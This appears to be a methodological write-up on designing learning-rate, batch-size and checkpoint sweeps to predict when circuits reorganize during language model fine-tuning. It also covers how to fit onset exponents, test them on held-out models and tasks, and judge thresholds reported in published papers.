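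An onset study would need to address two problems with the sweep. First, O'Neill and colleagues fixed the random seeds, so their results do not show how much a run varies by chance. Second, *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, found less transfer. The best learning rate and batch size differed strongly between models, even within one family or at the same size. Its measures were valid answers and performance on control questions about real people and things, which may be more sensitive to the settings than loss is.

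### What to settle before the first run

Researchers should fix the circuit measure, the noise floor and the onset criterion before they train anything, because a cutoff chosen after seeing the curves can make very different runs look consistent. A workable measure is the Jaccard index between each checkpoint's circuit and the pretrained model's circuit. Onset could then be the first checkpoint where the index is both below the noise floor and at least 0.2 below its average across repeated extractions from the pretrained model.

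The choice of cutoff matters less in a sweep than in a single run. If all runs follow the same curve at different speeds, a stricter cutoff delays every onset by the same factor and leaves the exponents for learning rate and batch size unchanged. Repeating the analysis with a second cutoff would test whether the exponents stay the same.

However, the exponents can depend on what is measured. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic at learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01, with three seeds per setting and 108 runs in total. The learning rate affected how fast a network generalized but not whether it did. An internal signal related to the curvature of the loss appeared before generalization, after about 5% of the steps to generalization at the lowest rate and about 76% at 0.003. If generalization took 100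 times as many steps at the lower of these two rates, the signal would take only about seven times as many, so an exponent fitted to one would be badly wrong for the other. A sweep of circuits therefore has to fit its exponents to measurements of the circuits rather than to behaviour.

The criterion also needs a rule for combining seeds. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) looked for the model size at which delayed generalization begins, and required a delay in every seed. On one arithmetic task, none of 18 model widths met this requirement. At one width, eight of ten seeds showed a delay but at least one did not, so that width did not qualify. Adding seeds makes such a rule harder to satisfy, whereas it only makes a median more precise.

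Extraction settings have to stay fixed too. Méloux and colleagues varied all of their extraction settings at once on a single task in GPT-2 small and extracted 330 circuits, which together contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. A researcher could vary the settings on the pretrained model, list every edge that appears in the resulting circuits, and use that list as a second test. If a fine-tuned circuit contains many edges outside the list, changes in the extraction settings are unlikely to explain them.

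Every sweep also needs controls. One is a copy of each model trained with the same settings on unrelated text, which shows how much the circuit changes under fine-tuning in general. Another is a task on which reorganization probably won't occur, such as naming the indirect object in GPT-2 small. A method that detects the onset of reorganization on that task at every learning rate is probably measuring noise.

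### Varying the settings separately

The table gives a possible grid for LoRA, built around the earlier example run. That run has a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0001, with onset at step 50, when the summed learning rate is 0.005.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.000025, 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 8, 32, 128 |
| Schedule | Constant, or linear decay to zero |
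| Dataset size | 400, 1,600, 6,400 or 25,600 examples |
| Seeds | 3 |

The sweep should include every combination of these values, because testing one setting at a single value of another can mislead. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian-first language models, swept the learning rate only at a batch size of 256, the worst of seven batch sizes tested. The high learning rate that performed best may have compensated for the small number of updates at that batch size. The final runs used a batch size of 64 and more than five times as many steps, and the paper warns that the preferred rate may not carry over to them.

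Li and Subramani ran into a similar problem when they followed circuits through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B. In the last phase, the model's developers switched to curated data and lowered the learning rate at the same time. The model had relied heavily on its circuit for naming the indirect object, but the circuit's necessity score fell from 50–70% to 9–13%. Either change could have caused the drop, and comparing those checkpoints can't separate their effects.

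Each run should end when its learning rate, summed over steps, reaches a fixed total, rather than after a fixed number of epochs. With epochs fixed, a larger dataset means more steps, so the effect of dataset size can't be separated from that of longer training. A total of 0.0256, about five times the level at which reorganization is expected to begin, takes 256 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and 1,024 steps at 0.000025. Runs with a decaying learning rate need twice as many steps. Warm-up should be very short or omitted, because a long warm-up hides much of the effect of the learning rate.

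With the total fixed in this way, dataset size changes only how often the examples repeat. By step 50 at a batch size of 32, a run on 400 examples has used each one four times, while runs on 1,600 or more examples have repeated none. If the 400-example runs reorganize at the same step as the others, onset does not depend on the number of distinct examples in that range. If they reorganize later or never, a threshold measured in examples on fresh data will not apply to repeated data.

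Fresh and repeated examples affect loss differently. O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated training on 5,000 examples with the same amount of training on 10,000 fresh ones, and validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. But repetition can also act like a higher learning rate. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) tested this for training that reuses each batch several times. If reuse only raised the effective learning rate, the best rate with four uses would be about a quarter of the best rate with one. The study tuned the learning rate separately for each combination of reuse and batch size, with the interpretation of the ratio between the best rates fixed before any data were seen. The grid above allows a similar check because it combines every dataset size with every learning rate.

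### Checkpoints, logs and seeds

A sweep with too few checkpoints early in training can fail to locate the onset of a change. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained four models at three learning rates each and saved them after 25, 50, 100, 200 and 375 updates. The transferred preference was already present on average at update 25 in all 12 combinations, so the onset could have been anywhere before that, and the runs can't show how it depends on the learning rate. The study also trained models without saving checkpoints and confirmed that they ended with the same weights as the checkpointed runs, a precaution worth copying.

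Spacing checkpoints by summed learning rate works better. If the first checkpoint is at a sum of 0.0002 and each later sum is √2 (about 1.4) times the previous one, there are 15 checkpoints up to 0.0256. At a constant rate of 0.0001, they fall at about steps 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 23, 32, 45, 64, 91, 128, 181 and 256. At 0.000025, they run from step 8 to step 1,024. Every run then has about the same resolution at the point where steady drift predicts onset. This doesn't bias the sweep toward steady drift, because in a constant-rate run the checkpoints also locate an onset at any other step to within a factor of 1.4, apart from rounding in the first few steps.

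At each checkpoint, the researcher should record the loss on the same held-out examples and the distance of the weights from their pretrained values. Springer and colleagues found that this distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate after fine-tuning a 30-million-parameter OLMo model, regardless of how long the model had been pretrained. Steady drift and random drift under Adam would both produce that result for runs of equal length. Within a run, however, doubling the number of steps doubles the distance under steady drift but raises it by only 41% under random drift, so the checkpoint records would distinguish the two.

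The number of seeds decides whether the exponents mean anything. The two seeds of Qwen3-235B differed by a factor of two in their last safe step, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.49 in the natural logarithm of onset. Two seeds give only a crude estimate, but it is enough for planning. The standard error of a fitted exponent is approximately

standard error = seed scatter / (√runs × spread of the setting)

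where the spread is the standard deviation of the setting's logarithm. For four learning rates a factor of two apart, it is 0.78. With one run at each rate, the standard error is 0.49 / (2 × 0.78), or about 0.3. The 95% interval, widened because there are only four runs, extends about 1.4 in each direction, so an estimate of −1 would be compatible with both 0 and −2. The grid has 144 constant-rate runs, which reduce the standard error to about 0.05.

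*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned models that write out their reasoning and recorded when they stopped doing so, at three learning rates with one seed each. Lower rates delayed the collapse of Llama-R1-8B on chemistry data, while Nemotron-7B collapsed quickly at all three rates. The direction of the effect in Llama-R1-8B is plausible, but three runs are too few to show whether halving the rate doubles or quadruples the time to collapse.

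### Fitting the exponents

If onset has the form T = k·η^a·B^b, taking logarithms turns it into a straight-line relationship:

ln T = ln k + a·ln η + b·ln B

Ordinary regression on the constant-rate runs then gives the exponents. For example, if onset comes at step 50 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and at step 205 at 0.000025, the learning-rate exponent is a = ln(205/50) / ln(1/4), or −1.02. If the error is small, this rules out fixed steps, fixed examples and random drift. If raising the batch size from 32 to 128 also moves onset from step 50 to step 27, the batch-size exponent is b = ln(27/50) / ln 4, or −0.44, which is much closer to noisy Adam (−0.5) than to steady drift (0).

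The regression should handle censored data, so that it can include runs that end before onset by recording their onset as "later than the last step". The fit should exclude the runs with a decaying learning rate, which then serve as its first test. If the steady-drift account is right, the sum of the learning rates over all steps up to onset should be the same in each of these runs as in the constant-rate runs.

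Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, have published the closest thing to such a law for a circuit. They trained 29 usable models from scratch, with 50 to 350 million parameters, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. Each of their own models trained on a billion tokens, with 30 checkpoints, most of them early. For every model, they measured how strongly its best attention head showed the induction pattern, fitted three connected straight lines to the curve and took the first bend as the onset. The number of updates to onset was approximately

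T = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the batch size and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each training sequence. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. Model size had no detectable effect once batch and context size were in the formula.

Here a larger batch brought onset forward in updates but delayed it in tokens, so neither count was constant at onset. The batch exponent of −0.37 lies between the exponents for steady drift and noisy Adam. Aoyama and colleagues saw little further change in onset above a batch size of 128, so a single exponent may be averaging over two regimes. A fine-tuning sweep should therefore also fit small and large batches separately.

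They fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, in five rounds. In most cases it explained 80 to 90% of the variation in the held-out models. They also retrained six settings with two more seeds, and the results varied little. But the held-out models came from the same mixture as the others, and every model they trained themselves had a peak learning rate of 0.0005. The formula therefore has no exponent for the learning rate, and it is unknown whether it would hold at other rates.

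Their schedule also makes the batch exponent slightly harder to interpret. Every run followed a cosine curve over a billion tokens, so the learning rate decayed over fewer steps in runs with larger batches. With a context of 1,024, the formula puts onset about 41% of the way through the run for a batch size of 512, when the learning rate has fallen to about 64% of its peak, and within the first 5% for a batch size of 16. A sweep with a constant learning rate would avoid this difference.

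### Checking whether the curves coincide

Comparing whole curves of circuit overlap uses every checkpoint and doesn't depend on the cutoff that defines onset, whereas a fit to onset times uses only one number from each run. The researcher plots the curves for all runs against steps, then against examples, summed learning rate, weight distance and training loss, and looks for the progress variable on which they lie closest together. A useful summary of the spread is the ratio between the values of that variable at which the last and first runs reach a given overlap.

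*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) ran a small version of this test on models that learned to match a teacher. It trained them for 300 steps at half, once and twice the default learning rate. The three runs spread by a factor of about 2.2 when measured against steps, but by only about 1.1 when measured against the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. This is good evidence for a summed-rate rule over a fourfold range of learning rates, but the comparison held every other setting fixed and did not concern circuits.

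The spread between seeds limits how closely runs at different settings can coincide. If three seeds at identical settings spread by a factor of 1.5, a spread of 1.5 across settings is the best any progress variable can achieve. If runs coincide on summed learning rate when their batch sizes are equal but form separate curves when their batch sizes differ, gradient noise is the likely reason, and rescaling by √B, where B is the batch size, should bring the curves together. Coincidence on training loss is weaker evidence, since a circuit change may itself lower the loss.

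### Predicting onset for models and tasks left out

Even correct exponents don't determine k, the constant that depends on the model and task. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) show in *ECHO* how far k can vary. They trained models to rank better responses above worse ones and found that many eventually repeated a single token endlessly. The cause was a nearly uniform shift in the model's final internal activations across positions, which the ranking loss hardly penalized. They measured when this collapse happened, not when a circuit changed.

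Under full fine-tuning, the collapse followed the summed learning rate. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues wrote down a prediction, based on two earlier runs on Llama-2, that a third would collapse between steps 200 and 300. It had collapsed by step 250. Few fine-tuning studies make such predictions, but this one covers a single run. The amount of training needed varied much more across base models fine-tuned with LoRA. Llama-2-7B collapsed within the basic budget of 504 steps, Qwen2.5-7B needed three times that budget and OLMo-2-7B needed six times. Three of the 17 models did not collapse within the budgets tested. These multiples are rough because only a few budgets were tested, but a step count from Llama-2 would have been far too low for OLMo-2.

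A held-out test should therefore separate two questions. The harder question is whether the rule can predict onset in a new model or task with no training run on it. The researcher would estimate k from the other models, perhaps also using starting competence, and compare the prediction with the simplest baseline, the typical onset step in those models. The easier question is whether one short run on the new model, used to set k, is enough to predict its onset at other settings. The baseline here is the onset step from that short run.

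Suppose the calibration run on a new model gives an onset at step 40, and the rule has exponents of −1 for the learning rate and −0.5 for the batch size. At a quarter of the learning rate and the same batch size, the rule predicts step 160 and the naive constant predicts 40. If the true onset is step 130, the rule is off by a factor of 1.2 and the constant by a factor of 3.3. Researchers should report the median factor for both over all the held-out runs, and separately how often the rule correctly predicts that no onset will occur. With three seeds per setting and the scatter assumed above, even a perfect rule would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5, because both the calibration run and the test run vary.

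A rule has to be tested on whole tasks and model families that were held out of the fit, rather than on randomly held-out runs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, when networks moved from addition to subtraction, those with the most spread-out starting circuit took 1.9 to 2.5 times as long as those with a concentrated one, both at a third and at three times the usual learning rate. That fits a rule in which the starting circuit changes k but not the learning-rate exponent. But on multiplication, networks that had first learned addition took 1,800 to 2,020 epochs, compared with 1,200 from scratch. A rule fitted to subtraction and tested on more subtraction runs would have seemed to work well, then failed on multiplication.

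### What the sweep would cost

With three tasks and six models, the full grid has 4 learning rates × 3 batch sizes × 2 schedules × 4 dataset sizes × 3 tasks × 6 models × 3 seeds, or 5,184 runs. A sweep could use far fewer runs by covering the full grid for only one model and task, which takes 288 runs, and testing the other 17 model-task pairs at four settings each. Those settings could be the reference setting, a quarter of the learning rate, four times the batch size and the decaying schedule. With three seeds, the 17 pairs add 204 runs.

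| Design | Training runs | Circuits to extract, at 15 checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid for all 18 pairs | 5,184 | 77,760 |
| Full grid for one pair, four settings for the others | 492 | 7,380 |

The quarter-rate and larger-batch runs are enough to tell all the accounts apart. At a quarter of the learning rate, fixed steps and fixed examples predict no change, steady drift and noisy Adam predict a fourfold delay, and the two random-drift accounts predict a sixteenfold delay. The two accounts in each pair predict different effects of batch size. The smaller design does not allow a detailed check that the exponents are the same in every model. If a learning-rate effect depends on batch size only in the largest models, 492 runs will probably not detect this.

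Circuit extraction would take about as much compute as training. Runs on the main grid last 720 steps on average, with an average batch size of 56, so each processes about 40,000 examples. EAP-IG with five blends and 500 input pairs needs 2,500 forward and backward passes per checkpoint, or 37,500 for a whole run, plus some additional forward passes, which take less compute. The prompts are usually shorter than the training examples, which reduces the compute per pass. The timings by O'Neill and colleagues are of little use for estimating the compute needed to measure onset, because they switched off evaluation and checkpointing to time training alone.

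A pilot can prevent mistakes that waste compute. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* started with one seed and a quarter of the token budget to find the best learning rates, then used eight seeds for 144 final runs. In a study of onset, 96 pilot runs with one seed would cover the whole grid for one pair and show whether the circuit reorganizes at all and whether the checkpoints bracket the change.

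### What published work has covered for circuits

No published study appears to have run a sweep that could establish a transferable rule for circuit reorganization in fine-tuning. The work on induction heads identifies when a circuit forms, but only in pretraining and at a single learning rate. The work on collapse predicts when collapse begins but doesn't examine circuits.

The nearest fine-tuning study tries to predict the final circuit, not when it forms. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, wanted to choose which parts of a model to train before training it. Circuits in the pretrained model can be a poor guide when the task is new. They therefore ran a very short fine-tuning on 1% of the data for one epoch, at 1% of the normal learning rate, to find the direction in which the weights start to move. They then estimated how important each neuron or component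 would be further along that direction:

future score ≈ current score + ½ · (S₀ + S_K) · K · Δθ

Here Δθ is the weight change in the short run, and K is how many times further the full training is assumed to move the weights. S₀ and S_K measure how quickly the score changes with the weights at the start and at the extrapolated point. Because no single K is correct, the method averages over ten values of K. Using 10% of the data for the short run gave worse results than using 1%.

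This method could be used to predict the onset of reorganization, although Chen, Zhu and Wang do not use it that way. A researcher could increase K gradually and note the value at which the predicted circuit first falls below the noise floor. Multiplying that value by the summed learning rate of the short run would give a forecast to compare with the true onset. This would work only if the weights keep moving in roughly their initial direction, which is most plausible when reorganization happens early.

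### Judging a threshold from an incomplete paper

Most papers that report a threshold omit some details readers need, but the settings they do give often allow a quick check. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked a quantity that becomes positive when the signal for the right word exceeds competition from near-synonyms. With LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0002, the quantity was negative for the first four epochs in five architectures and then became positive. At 0.00005, it stayed negative for all ten epochs. The paper presents this as confirmation that the learning rate must exceed a threshold.

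However, ten epochs at 0.00005 have the same summed learning rate as two and a half epochs at 0.0002, and the faster runs had not changed by that point either. The slower run may have stopped too early. Running it for at least 20 epochs would test this, since that would take it past the sum at which the faster runs changed.

The table lists what to look for in any such paper and what to assume when it is missing.

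| Look for | If the paper leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Whether the measure concerns circuits, other internal signals or behaviour | Treat the threshold as a claim about the measure used and nothing else |
| A noise floor for circuit changes | Give little weight to a change in up to about a quarter of the edges |
| The onset criterion, and whether it was fixed in advance | Check whether another reasonable cutoff would move the date |
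| The checkpoint steps | Write the onset as a range. If the first checkpoint already shows the change, the onset is only "before" that step |
| Peak learning rate, warm-up and schedule | Calculate the summed learning rate for both a constant rate and a linear decay, and keep both values |
| Batch size, including batches pooled into one update | Do not convert between steps and examples |
| Full fine-tuning or LoRA, with rank, α and scaling | Do not apply the threshold to another method |
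| The optimizer | Assume Adam only provisionally. O'Neill and colleagues found that Muon, a newer optimizer, worked best at about a third of the rate |
| Number of epochs and distinct examples | Do not read an example count as a count of fresh examples |
| Number of seeds | Allow for a factor of two in either direction |
| Runs in which no onset occurred | Treat the threshold as conditional on the change happening |
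| Which settings the researchers varied | Assume the threshold holds only at the values they tested |
| A prediction for a run outside the fit, compared with a constant | Treat the formula as a description of the runs that produced it |
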